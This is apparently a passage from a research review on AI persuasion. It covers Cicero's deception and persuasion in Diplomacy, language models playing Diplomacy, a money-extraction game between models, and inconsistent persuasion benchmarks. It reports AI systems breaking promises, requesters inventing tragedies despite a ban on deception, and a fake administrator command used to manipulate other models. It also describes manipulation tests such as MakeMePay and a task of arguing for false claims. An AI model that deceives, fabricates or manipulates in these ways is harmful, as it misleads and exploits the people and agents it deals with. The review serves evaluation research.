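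Total influence depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If 8% of Cicero's messages to people were persuasion attempts, it made about 560 and succeeded about 60 times. People made about 180 attempts on each other and succeeded about 40 times. Cicero had more seats, but per seat it changed people's plans about as often as people did. Its attempts succeeded less often, and it made up for this by sending more messages. A company choosing a negotiating agent might care more about total influence, since extra messages from an AI cost almost nothing.

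### Suspicion of the bot

Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people, yet people trusted it less. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges in both cases. Players admitted telling 45 lies to other people, and the recipients caught only five.

People also lied more to Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, or about 5.3%, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report a sixfold difference, 3.7% against 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. The researchers suggest that players lied more freely to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

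After the games, players filled in a survey, with 42 responses to most questions. A third agreed that they had been able to make plans with other people, and 29% with the AI players. Similarly, 45% agreed that people communicated transparently, but only 17% that the AI did. In an interview for the University of Southern California, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and does not reflect what it is doing (Lee, 2024, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*). The low rate of broken commitments is hard to reconcile with his claim that Cicero's messages do not reflect its actions. Its commitments may often have been too vague to break, or its messages may have misrepresented its wider plans while staying accurate about single moves.

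### Cicero against copies of itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In 60 games, the three wrote normally. In another 60, only the parts of their messages about game actions got through, in AMR form. In the last 60, the program replaced each message with a random one from an old human game, matched for the year and the sending and receiving powers. If the content of Cicero's messages helped it, the copies sending random messages should have done worst.

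The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each factor separately affected the number of supply centers a copy held at the end. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, was worth 2.8 extra supply centers (plausible range 2.0 to 3.6). The best form of communication, AMR only, was worth 0.2 more than random messages (plausible range −0.5 to 0.9). The estimated effect of the choice of power was therefore about fourteen times as large as that of the choice of messages, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect of any form of communication from that of random messages.

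This is good evidence that Cicero's messages make little difference to other copies of Cicero, but weak evidence about people. Copies of Cicero were the least responsive pairing in the games with people, at 7.0%, and a speaker can't gain much from listeners who rarely change their plans. Other listeners respond more, since sending messages more than doubled Cicero's score against Meta's simple imitation agents. The comparison with France also makes the effect of talking look smaller than it may be, because France is much easier to play than most powers. The data can't rule out a gain of 0.9 supply centers from talking, which would still be worth having.

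### Does "strategy, not talk" follow?

The argument for strategy is that Cicero beat people even though it was worse than they were at changing a listener's move, so something else must explain its wins. Its choice of moves is the obvious candidate, especially since Meta had already built Diplodocus, a program that plays very well in a version of Diplomacy without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Diplodocus signalling cooperation through moves that had no direct tactical purpose, so players can build some trust without words.

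But talking can help a player in ways that neither formula measures. It can reveal what a neighbour is about to do, or keep a neighbour from attacking without changing any move the neighbour had planned. In Meta's league, Cicero joined more supported attacks after talking, which suggests a benefit of this kind. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert and one of Cicero's authors, also thinks its talk mattered. According to *AI Finds A Way*, he observed that Cicero learned to exploit features of the communication phase.

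A direct test would have Cicero play people with its messages blocked or scrambled. If it still won as often, it wouldn't need its messages to win. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a similar test, with five to ten more games in which Cicero could send people only the move-related content of its messages. With so few games, only a large drop in its win rate would be detectable. Until someone runs a larger version, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that Cicero didn't win by being more persuasive than its opponents.

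### How reliable are the measurements?

The researchers checked their program against expert readings of 4,792 messages. The sample contained 28 broken commitments, and the program found 20 of them, a recall of 0.71. It also raised 19 false alarms, so only about half the cases it flagged were real, a precision of 0.51. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few real cases. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.85.

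The program misread some messages. In one game, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if Turkey forced it out of Serbia. The program took this as a promise to move to Serbia, then flagged Italy for not going there. It also tended to invent moves when a player replied only "Sure". Because it looked only at moves, it missed a player who falsely agreed to an alliance. Across all 24 games, the program flagged 228 broken commitments, and more than a hundred of them may be false alarms. The finding that people break their word about twice as often as Cicero is therefore uncertain, especially if people's looser phrasing led to more misreadings.

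Players' own labels are no substitute. In one exchange, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labeled the message truthful, and moved there anyway, though it may have been sincere when it sent the message. The same research group later built a different detector, which estimates what players stand to gain or lose from a proposal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports that when this detector flags a lie it is usually right, but that it misses many lies. The detector still depends on AMR and works only on negotiations that mention specific actions.

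The persuasion figures are more trustworthy, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. If the errors affected every pairing equally, they would hardly change the rates and would not change the ranking. But the errors may have been uneven, because the program looked back only to the previous message, and both people and Cicero often settled a move over a long exchange. If people relied on such exchanges more than Cicero did, the study understates how persuasive people were.

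The lack of a base rate is a bigger problem, because players can change their plans unprompted during a ten-minute turn and sometimes match a suggestion by chance. If such matches followed 7% of suggestions, a success rate of 7% would mean that the messages had no effect. This might be the case when Cicero writes to itself, since it recalculates its plans throughout the turn. The self-play games with random messages could be used to check, because any copy that "followed" a suggestion from an unrelated game did so by coincidence. How often this happened would give a base rate for Cicero. To get one for people, the researchers would have to withhold some messages at random.

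All four success rates are inflated because they include moves the listener was about to choose anyway, and there is no base rate to subtract. This can't easily explain why people did better than Cicero with the same kind of listener, because people would have to be more likely than Cicero to suggest such moves.

The way the researchers counted attempts might also have put Cicero at a disadvantage. They describe an attempt as a suggestion from the sender, and if that includes suggestions the listener already planned to follow, each of those lowers the sender's success rate. Cicero would probably make more of them, because its planner sensibly limits its suggestions to moves the other player is reasonably likely to make.

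People may also have ignored Cicero for reasons unrelated to its arguments. During a game, the average person received about 100 messages from copies of Cicero and about 33 from other people, and had ten minutes a turn to read and answer them. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could overwhelm inexperienced players and suggest fifteen-minute turns. Players also knew that a bot was present and soon worked out which opponents it controlled. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their guesses scored 0.58 after one turn and 0.81 by the end. Cicero's 10.9% success rate therefore comes from games with people who mostly knew or suspected that they were talking to a bot. It might have done better in Meta's league, where nobody had been warned.

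An AI agent that has to identify itself would face the same suspicion, so the lower figure may be more realistic for commercial negotiation. But it doesn't measure how good Cicero's messages were. Researchers could test that by having people and Cicero write under the same label, then comparing their success rates.

### Diplomacy tests of general language models

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and a large archive of human games. Since 2025, researchers have had general-purpose models play Diplomacy from a written description of the board. None of the tests described below measures whether these models persuade human players, so they can't show that the 21.1% to 10.9% gap has closed. The tests do suggest that Cicero's combination of excellent orders and mediocre persuasion was specific to Cicero, since general-purpose models often struggle to give legal orders.

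In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small Mistral model. The score is roughly the number of years a player survives plus the supply centers it holds, with a bonus for winning early. In the 2025 preprint, scores ranged from 29.4 for Google's small Gemma 3 to 41.2 for OpenAI's o3, with Moonshot's Kimi-K2 second at 40.6. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

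Better orders had a large effect on results. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to discourage models from leaving units in place, Devstral-Small went from winning three games in ten to nine in ten. The new instructions mainly covered how to use armies and fleets. Someone who saw only the results might have credited the model with better diplomacy, the same mistake Wongkamjan and colleagues found in popular accounts of Cicero.

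The study also compared its two best models with and without messages. With messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Without them, it led by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Other players stayed friendlier towards o3 as its army grew, so Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships held it back by making it reluctant to attack its allies. If so, being good at diplomacy can leave a player with less territory. The evidence is weak, because with 20 games per model, the difference of about 2.5 points between the two leads could also be chance. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) uses a similar design for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and o1, running each set-up once with negotiation and once without, but neither study's comparison isolates persuasion.

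Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion separately. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave Turkey one round of messages to improve relations. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 mini played Turkey, and Mistral-Small played everyone else. The researchers told Turkey which persuasion method to use and ran 20 trials of each method. An attempt succeeded if another power changed its label for Turkey from "Enemy" to anything friendlier.

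Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved very little. Lies worked 11% of the time, and sincere apologies also did better than reasoned argument. The most effective method, a fake administrator's command to obey, worked 31% of the time. This deception exploits a weakness that few human players would share. The design improves on the 2024 study by starting every listener from the same known attitude, but it records only what listeners call Turkey afterwards. A power that relabels Turkey "Unfriendly" may still attack it on the next move.

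The same models often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues followed four models through eight games each, using GPT-4o to identify promises and judge whether the model kept them. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. These figures aren't directly comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. Some of the broken promises may also have been mistakes rather than deception, because a model can mean to help an ally but write an invalid order. Models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another unit, and according to the preprint, they often got support orders wrong.

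General models can also learn from play. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, as it trained on thousands of Diplomacy games. Its way of negotiating changed, and two of the clearest markers of how far training had gone were whether it posed as Napoleon, with royal titles, and whether it asked questions to gather intelligence. These changes don't necessarily show that it learned to persuade, because it earned 1 point for each supply center it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent while players were planning moves, whether or not the message influenced anyone. Some of its new habits may have helped it win allies, and others may just have been easy ways to produce more messages.

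There is some evidence that how people talk in Diplomacy is related to how well they do. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label tactics in about 4,000 human games. Players who discussed specific moves, built rapport or explained their reasoning tended to gain more supply centers that game year. The correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.24, and don't show that talk caused the gains. Players who put more effort into their messages may also put more effort into their moves, and a player who is doing well may attract more offers.

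Li and colleagues then had three small models write the next message in 1,000 real negotiations. The models used different tactics from people, offering less reassurance and fewer personal opinions. Training on messages from successful human players brought their tactics closer to people's. But Li and colleagues did not have these models play the game, so it is unknown whether writing more like successful players would have won them allies.

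In some games, talk has little chance to matter. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a war game between two models, which sent each other 1,804 free-form messages during the tests. They accepted one of 14 peace offers and three of 46 ceasefire offers. These refusals are weak evidence of how persuasive the models were, because peace ended the match as a draw worth 1 point and a win was worth 3. A model that expected to win had good reason to refuse, however well its opponent argued. Talk can matter more in Diplomacy, because two players can both gain at a third's expense.

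## The case that the party being asked decides the outcome

In the 2024 Diplomacy games, the listener mattered about as much as the speaker, since people persuaded Cicero much less often than they persuaded each other. But those games had only two kinds of player. Sadab and colleagues compared fifteen agents in a simpler game, where one agent asks another for money, and concluded that the agent being asked has far more influence on the result than the agent asking. Their evidence is strong for that game, but its rules and instructions favour that conclusion.

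### One agent asks and the other holds the money

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) introduced the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game. In the later version by Sadab and colleagues, the requester plays a fundraiser, and the holder has won $100 in an imaginary lottery, which it may donate or invest if it thinks that reasonable. Each agent takes up to ten turns, and only the holder can see how much is left.

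The instructions ban deception but also let the requester make up a story about who needs the money, so it is unclear where a permitted story ends and a lie begins. When Sakhawat and Sadab read transcripts from their own version, which also banned deception, they found requesters inventing names, organisations and personal tragedies.

A third model, Grok-4.1-Fast, acts as judge and records any dollar amount the holder commits. On 60 randomly chosen replies, its figures differed from those of human annotators by 22 cents on average, though it did much worse on replies chosen for their difficulty. Grok-4.1-Fast also competed in the tournament and had the best record as a holder, which makes it an awkward choice of judge. However, Sadab and colleagues estimate that judging errors account for less than 1% of the variation in results.

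Holders did well overall. They kept more than half the money in 83% of games, and the average transfer was about $21.

### How to divide the credit

In the late 1970s, the psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the Social Relations Model to separate three influences on how one person sees another. For example, how much John likes James depends on how much John likes people in general, how much people in general like James, and anything particular to the two of them. Researchers cannot use the model if each person belongs to only one pair (Kenny, 2021). One suitable design is a round robin, in which everyone meets everyone else.

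A small made-up tournament shows how the calculation works. Each cell gives the amount the holder hands over.

| | Requester 1 | Requester 2 | Holder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder A | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| Holder B | $80 | $90 | $85 |
| Requester's average | $40 | $50 | $45 |

Variance measures how far results spread around their average, using squared distances. The four results are $45, $35, $35 and $45 from the overall average of $45, and the squares of those distances add up to 6,500. To find the holders' share, we replace each result with its holder's average. All four are then $40 from the overall average, and the squares add up to 6,400, which is 98.5% of the total. Doing the same with the requesters' averages gives four distances of $5 and a sum of 100, or 1.5%.

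The requesters and holders account for all the variance in this example because Requester 2 gets exactly $10 more than Requester 1 from both holders. If Requester 2 got $70 from Holder B instead of $90, it would do $10 worse than Requester 1 with Holder B and $10 better with the other holder. The requesters' averages would then be equal, so they would account for none of the variance. The holders would account for 98% and the particular pairings for the other 2%. In real tournaments, the same two agents also get different results when they play again, so each pair has to meet several times. Sadab and colleagues had every requester play every holder four or six times.

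Comparing variances makes the smaller influence look relatively smaller than it is in dollars, because variance squares the differences. In the table, switching holders changes the result by $80 and switching requesters changes it by $10, a ratio of eight to one. The ratio of the variances is 64 to one.

### What the tournament found

Across all 1,049 games, the holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, the requester's identity for 2%, and the particular pairing for about 3%. Nearly half the variance was between games played by the same two agents in the same roles, so it is too strong to say that the holder decides the outcome.

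The 2% figure understates how much the requester matters in dollars. Models gave away between $0 and $83.50 on average as holders, and took between about $9 and $32 on average as requesters. The lowest requester, Qwen3-8B, had a technical failure on the first turn in 35 games, half of those it played in that role. It took about $18 on average in the rest. With those failures excluded, the best requester still took about $17 more per game than the worst, a large difference given that the average transfer is $21.

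A few unusual agents could also account for much of the holders' share. Grok-4.1-Fast, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 never lost a game as holders and gave away almost nothing. Two others were models that the researchers had trained to persuade, and one of these gave away far more than any other agent. Sadab and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation without them.

| Agents included | Games | Holder's share | Requester's share |
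|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 47% | 2% |
| Without the three unbeaten holders | 839 | 41% | 3% |
| Without the two specially trained agents | 779 | 29% | 2% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22% | 4% |

The third row is probably the fairest summary for anyone choosing among existing models, because a company could use the unbeaten holders, whereas the specially trained pair existed only for this study. Even in the last row, the holder's share is about five times the requester's, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 8.9 times. That range doesn't account for the choice of agents, so a different set of fifteen could give a different result.

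In the earlier tournament, results also varied more by holder than by requester, though the gap was smaller. Sakhawat and Sadab had eight models play 280 games. Holders' average losses ranged from 4% to 37% of the money, and requesters' average takings ranged from 11% to 28%. The variance among the holders' averages was roughly three times that among the requesters'. DeepSeek V3.2, the highest-rated persuader, took 65% from Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, but only 9% from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

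People seem to be different. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2018) studied people bargaining over a fixed amount and found that the particular pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than the individuals' own characteristics did. Two people can't repeat a negotiation afresh because they remember the first one, so the study used twins as stand-ins for each other. When two people negotiated with each other, their twins did the same separately.

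One possible reason for the contrast is that language models adapt less to whoever they are dealing with. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared thirteen models as bargainers against six families of counterpart. The bargaining model explained two to eight times as much of the variation in bargaining behaviour as the type of counterpart did. Another possible reason is that the tasks differ, since the holder in the transfer game can refuse everyone.

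### Changing what the requester asks for

A small requester share might only mean that the fifteen requesters wrote similar messages. To check this, Sadab and colleagues had requesters raise money for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group of people in a humanitarian crisis in the other half. Some research on charity has found that people give more to an identifiable individual, although a large replication did not.

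The change affected the messages. Requesters named someone in 80% of their turns when raising money for one person and 44% when raising it for a group. But holders gave almost the same amounts, averaging $19.80 for the individual and $22.02 for the group. The difference shrinks further without the 35 failed games, all of which were appeals for an individual.

The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any real difference is too small to matter. They set the limit at a fifth of a standard deviation, and the result fell within it. That limit is generous, at about $6.50 a game, or nearly a third of the average gift. The data put a tighter limit on any increase, making it unlikely that appealing for an individual raised gifts by more than about $1.10.

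This result is weak evidence that the requester's words don't matter in general, because it concerns only one feature of an appeal, and that feature may not work on people either. Sadab and colleagues also measured seven features of the messages, including their length, their urgency and whether they asked for a specific sum. On their own, these features and the choice of cause explained 14% of the variance. Once the researchers accounted for which two agents were playing, the seven features added only about 4 percentage points. Even this may overstate their effect. Games in which the holder gives something last longer and contain more requests for specific sums, so the giving may have led to the requests.

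The requesters also used a narrow range of methods. They described 36% of their turns as building rapport or expressing gratitude, 17% as appealing to emotion, and only 0.6% as logical argument. A fundraiser with an invented cause has no evidence to offer, unlike Tom, who could show Mara that two hammers stick. In the experiments with human listeners, AI systems that made many factual claims were the most successful at changing opinions. The tournament hardly tested that approach, so its requesters may have been less persuasive than the same models would be with real information.

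### What the first reply predicts

The results suggest that firm holders differ from weak ones from the start, rather than in how long they hold out under pressure. In 47% of games the holder gave nothing, and in 71% of the rest it made its first gift on the first turn. The size of that gift predicted the final result well. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50.

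Sadab and colleagues then compared how often each holder refused on the first turn with how much it lost overall. They counted any first reply that committed no money as a refusal, including a request for proof. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.73, where −1 would mean that holders who refused more often always lost less. Every holder that refused at least 75% of opening requests gave away less than 13% of its money.

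A holder that rarely refuses does not always lose much. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash refused only 27% of opening requests, the lowest rate of all, but its first gifts averaged $4.53 and it lost only 10.8% overall. A test that recorded only whether the holder gave something would rate it as one of the weakest holders, so the size of the first gift is worth recording too.

Part of the correlation between refusals and losses is built in, because money given on the first turn counts towards the total loss. Luck in the same games could also affect both figures. To reduce that effect, the researchers measured refusals in half of each holder's games and losses in the other half, and found a correlation of −0.75. It was almost as strong with only twenty opening requests per holder, so a company could roughly rank candidate agents without running a tournament. The researchers have not yet tried this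 with a fixed set of requests, which is how a company would probably do it.

Each agent wrote private notes before replying. When a holder's notes identified the message as an attempt at persuasion, the odds that it gave money on that turn were about a third lower. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified persuasion in 22% of its turns, one of the highest rates, and still gave away 30% of its money.

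How a holder refuses may also matter. In the earlier tournament, holders that often asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more (correlation 0.38), while those that often said a flat "no" tended to keep slightly less (−0.14). Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that a flat refusal invites another argument, while a demand for proof puts the burden on the requester. A simpler explanation for the second result is that holders say "no" more often in games where they have already given something and the requester keeps asking. Asking for proof is also unusually safe in this game because no requester can supply any. In a real sale, an honest seller might produce the inspection report, and the buyer's agent would then have to decide how to respond.

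Sakhawat and Sadab also report that requesters who obtained three or more separate gifts took 61% of the money, compared with 22% for those who obtained a single gift. They take this as evidence that asking in small steps works. However, a requester can only collect three gifts from a holder willing to give three times, so the difference may be due more to the holders than to the method.

### Training a model to give way

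If firmness is a habit, training should be able to change it. Sadab and colleagues first tested whether teaching a model to persuade would make the model itself easier to persuade. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, by training it further on 8,000 persuasive conversations about subjects such as charity, health and finance. The model always learned the persuader's part, so its training included almost no examples of anyone declining a request.

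When each model played as a holder with the same instructions and opponents, the original gave away 12.4% of its money and the fine-tuned one 83.5%. The difference was already present on the first turn, when the original gave something in 14% of games and the fine-tuned model in 71%.

The training seems to have brought little benefit in return. As a requester, the fine-tuned model took 19.8% of the money. The original model's official figure is 9.1%, but that includes the 35 failed games. Without them, it took about 18%. A company that trained a sales agent this way might therefore get one that sells about as well as before but gives away much more.

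It is less clear which part of the training made the model give away more. The lack of refusals may be the cause, but the researchers did not train a comparison model on similar conversations that included refusals. They also removed hedged language from the examples and added a short empathetic opening to most of the persuader's turns, and learning that style might by itself make a model more generous. The two versions also ran on different systems, the original through a commercial service and the fine-tuned one in compressed form on local machines. A second model fine-tuned in the same way gave away 43%, but its original version did not play, so there is no baseline.

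*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports another side effect of this kind of training. Fine-tuning on harmless persuasive text made a similar small model more likely to try to persuade users unprompted, including on some harmful topics. A test that only measured how well the model persuades when told to would miss both side effects.

### Training a model to hold firm

The second experiment used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each role. The holder copy learned from 842 replies by Grok-4.1-Fast and Grok-4, all from games where they kept the full $100. The requester copy learned from 595 messages by two DeepSeek models in games where they obtained money.

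Before training, Qwen3-4B gave away 94.8% of its money as a holder, usually within three turns. After training, it gave away 1.0%. The requester copy also improved, from taking 43.6% to 68.0%, although these figures come from games against two other small models. An earlier run with a slightly different pair of opponents found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the trained and untrained copies play one another. The table shows the share of the money that changed hands.

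| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Training the holder changed the outcome far more than training the requester, which changed it very little. This comparison is unfair to the requester, because the untrained requester already took 90.6% from the untrained holder, so training could add at most 9.4 percentage points. Against other holders, where there was more room to improve, the requester went from 43.6% to 68.0%, which shows that a better requester can make a substantial difference.

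Both of the trained holder's opponents were versions of the same small model, so its near-perfect record may not hold against stronger ones. It also learned only from games in which the holder gave nothing, and it kept everything in 98% of its own games. The training may have taught it to refuse every request, which is a good strategy only if no request should be granted.

### The instruction to keep the money

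The most serious limitation is that every holder had instructions to keep as much money as possible. The holder's large share of the variance may therefore partly reflect how closely each model follows instructions. Suppose an appeal persuades two models equally, but one treats the instruction as a firm rule and the other as advice. The first would give nothing and the second might give $50.

Sadab and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B gave away almost seven times as much as the original under the same instruction, so the instruction alone can't explain the differences. But fine-tuning could have made the model worse at following instructions rather than easier to persuade.

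Testing a neutral instruction, such as "give what you judge reasonable", would help, and the researchers name this as the next thing to test. They expect it could reduce the holder's share. It could also increase that share, if models differ more in generosity than in obedience. Related work suggests that the wording matters. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that slight changes to the prompt significantly affect what language models decide in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with another who has no say.

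For some uses the distinction is unimportant. A shop that tells its refund agent to protect the budget wants it to do so under pressure, and an agent that stops following its instructions after hearing a sad story is a problem whatever the explanation. But most negotiating agents also have to make deals, and the tournament does not test how they balance making deals with protecting the budget.

The structure of the game also favours the holder, who makes the only decision that moves money, while the requester can only talk. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) found a similar imbalance in simulated sales that gave buyers and sellers different emotions. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal ranged from 0.4% with angry buyers to 29% with happy ones, but only from 6% to 18% across the sellers' emotions. The study attributes part of this difference to the rule that gave the buyer the final choice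 to accept, reject or continue.

In an ordinary sale, Mara has the piano and Tom has the money, both can make offers, and either can walk away. Tom can also improve his offer, whereas a requester in the transfer game has nothing to trade. The holder's advantage is therefore most likely to carry over to situations that resemble the game, such as a customer asking a company's agent for a refund or a discount. Sadab and colleagues expect that this advantage may be smaller when the requester can supply evidence or make enforceable commitments.

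### Are good persuaders harder to persuade?

Sakhawat and Sadab gave each of eight models two ratings, similar to chess ratings, one for persuading and one for resisting persuasion. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.33, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek V3.2 came first at persuading and fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 came first at resisting and fifth at persuading. A company that tests an agent only as a persuader can't assume from these results that it will also resist persuasion.

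They conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, but eight models are too few to establish that. The true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.5 to 0.8, and calculating it from the ratings instead of the rankings gives 0.63. Sadab and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between win rates in the two roles among their fifteen agents, and acknowledge that this does not rule out a moderate relationship.

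Sakhawat and Sadab also found that every model had a higher rating for resisting than for persuading, which they call a defensive advantage. Both ratings started at 1,500, and whatever one side gained in a game, the other lost. Since holders kept about 80% of the money on average, ratings for resisting were bound to rise and ratings for persuading to fall. The pattern therefore reflects how hard it was to get money in this game, and does not mean that each model is better at resisting than at persuading in general.

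*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) measured changes in belief and found that the models best at convincing others, Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to convince. Mistral-Nemo was easy to persuade in the money game too, giving away 43%, but it was one of the weakest requesters in that game.

No study has found that an agent's results as a requester predict its results as a holder well enough for a company to rely on. Claude Opus 4.6 took the fourth-most money in the fifteen-agent tournament, but it gave away 30% as a holder. A company that tested it only as a requester would have missed this.

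## The case that persuasiveness is not one measurable ability

A model that is good at getting money from other agents may be bad at other kinds of persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, a safety report released with the model in 2025, gives results for MakeMePay, the con-artist game, and MakeMeSay, the codeword game. In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model. But OpenAI's deep research system collected the most money, 21% of the total available, because GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only $2 or $3. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%. Which system looks more persuasive depends on the game and, in MakeMePay, on whether one counts payments or dollars.

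Dementaviciute and colleagues checked how common this problem is by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models, from small open models to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The rankings had little in common. The researchers conclude that a persuasion score describes a model on one task and may be a poor guide to its performance on others. Their evidence that the rankings differ is strong. It is less clear why they differ, and almost none of the evidence comes from bargaining.

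### Four ways to score a persuader

The tests use different criteria for success. In the test of stated belief, the simulated persuadee rates a social or political claim from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The persuader's score is the change in rating divided by the largest change possible. If the rating rises from 2 to 4, the score is 0.67, because it rose two points out of a possible three.

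In a test of judged argument, each model explains why a speaker should choose one of two debate arguments, but there is no listener to persuade. Instead, GPT-4o decides whether the explanation is more persuasive than one GPT-4 wrote for the same choice. GPT-4o sees each pair of explanations in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first.

MakeMePay measures persuasion in money. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the model with the $100 has instructions to use it rationally. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the game ends at the first donation, so a con artist who settles for $2 can't ask for more later, whereas a requester in the transfer game could.

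In MakeMeSay, the persuader wins if the listener says a codeword, such as "crate", before the persuader does and then can't guess which word it was. A win shows that a model can steer a conversation without arousing suspicion, which is a different skill from getting a good price.

One model can get very different results on different persuasion tests. OpenAI had people rate replies to posts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. A reply from o1 had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated higher than a persuasive human reply. In MakeMePay, the same model collected 4% of the money.

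A persuasive text may also be poorly argued. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes debates about British politics among 13 people and nine versions of language models. The debating platform recorded each side's commitments, so a program could decide the winner by formal rules. Human raters ranked all nine model versions as more persuasive than every human debater, but the models ranked much lower by the formal rules. The study didn't use a simulated persuadee, so a bad simulation can't explain this gap.

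### How far the rankings agree

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the tests by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. They excluded one of the nine tests from most of the analysis because its results were too unstable. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of the other eight.

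| Tests compared | Models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | All fifteen | 0.25 |
| Five tests of rational persuasion | All fifteen | 0.56 |
| Three tests of manipulation | All fifteen | 0.03 |
| All eight | Ten smaller models | 0.35 |
| All eight | Five frontier models | 0.00 |

Claude Fable 5.1 finished in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation. The manipulation tests are MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and a test in which the model argues for a false claim. Seven different models came first on at least one of the original nine tests.

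Noise within each test can't explain much of the low correlation between tests. Each of the eight tests ranked the models similarly on two halves of its items, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. The choice of models matters more, since a different set of fifteen could plausibly give an average anywhere from 0 to 0.50. But even 0.50 is well below 0.7, a common standard for two measures of the same thing.

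The result for the frontier models sounds the most alarming because regulators worry most about the most capable models, but one model can change it a lot. If two tests rank five models identically, and one model then drops from first to last on one test while the other four keep their order, the correlation falls from 1 to 0. A single model that argues well but refuses to manipulate could therefore remove all the agreement between two tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 comes close to that description.

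The contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation is also tentative. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, so a gap this large could easily appear by chance. The two categories overlap too, since one of the five tests of rational persuasion gives the persuader a list of manipulative strategies.

### Ability and willingness

A model can score badly because it persuades badly or because it declines to try. This distinction matters in the false-claim test, which Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted from *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. The model receives a factual question and a wrong answer, and writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. The simulated persuadee reads the paragraph and answers the question. Each model wrote eleven paragraphs for each of 120 questions, one per persuasion strategy, for a total of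 1,320.

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The table compares GPT-5.6-Sol with a hypothetical model that declines 12% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, and persuades at the median rate. The overall scores assume that a model never misleads the persuadee when it declines.

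| | Paragraphs that support the claim | Success rate of those paragraphs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36% | 91% | About 33% |
| Imaginary median persuader | 88% | 63% | About 55% |

The better persuader gets the lower score. Similarly, the real models' scores depended mainly on how often they declined (correlation −0.81). Counting only the paragraphs that supported the false claim raised the test's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

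This second way of scoring may overrate models that decline often. GPT-5.6-Sol chose which claims to support, and it may have chosen the more plausible ones. If those claims were also easier to argue persuasively, its 91% overstates how well it would have done with the rest.

Outright refusals have a smaller effect. Dementaviciute and colleagues score a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and so came last, although nobody knows how well it would have played. Leaving out all refusals raises the average correlation across the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34, and more than half of that increase comes from leaving out Claude Fable 5.1's MakeMeSay refusals.

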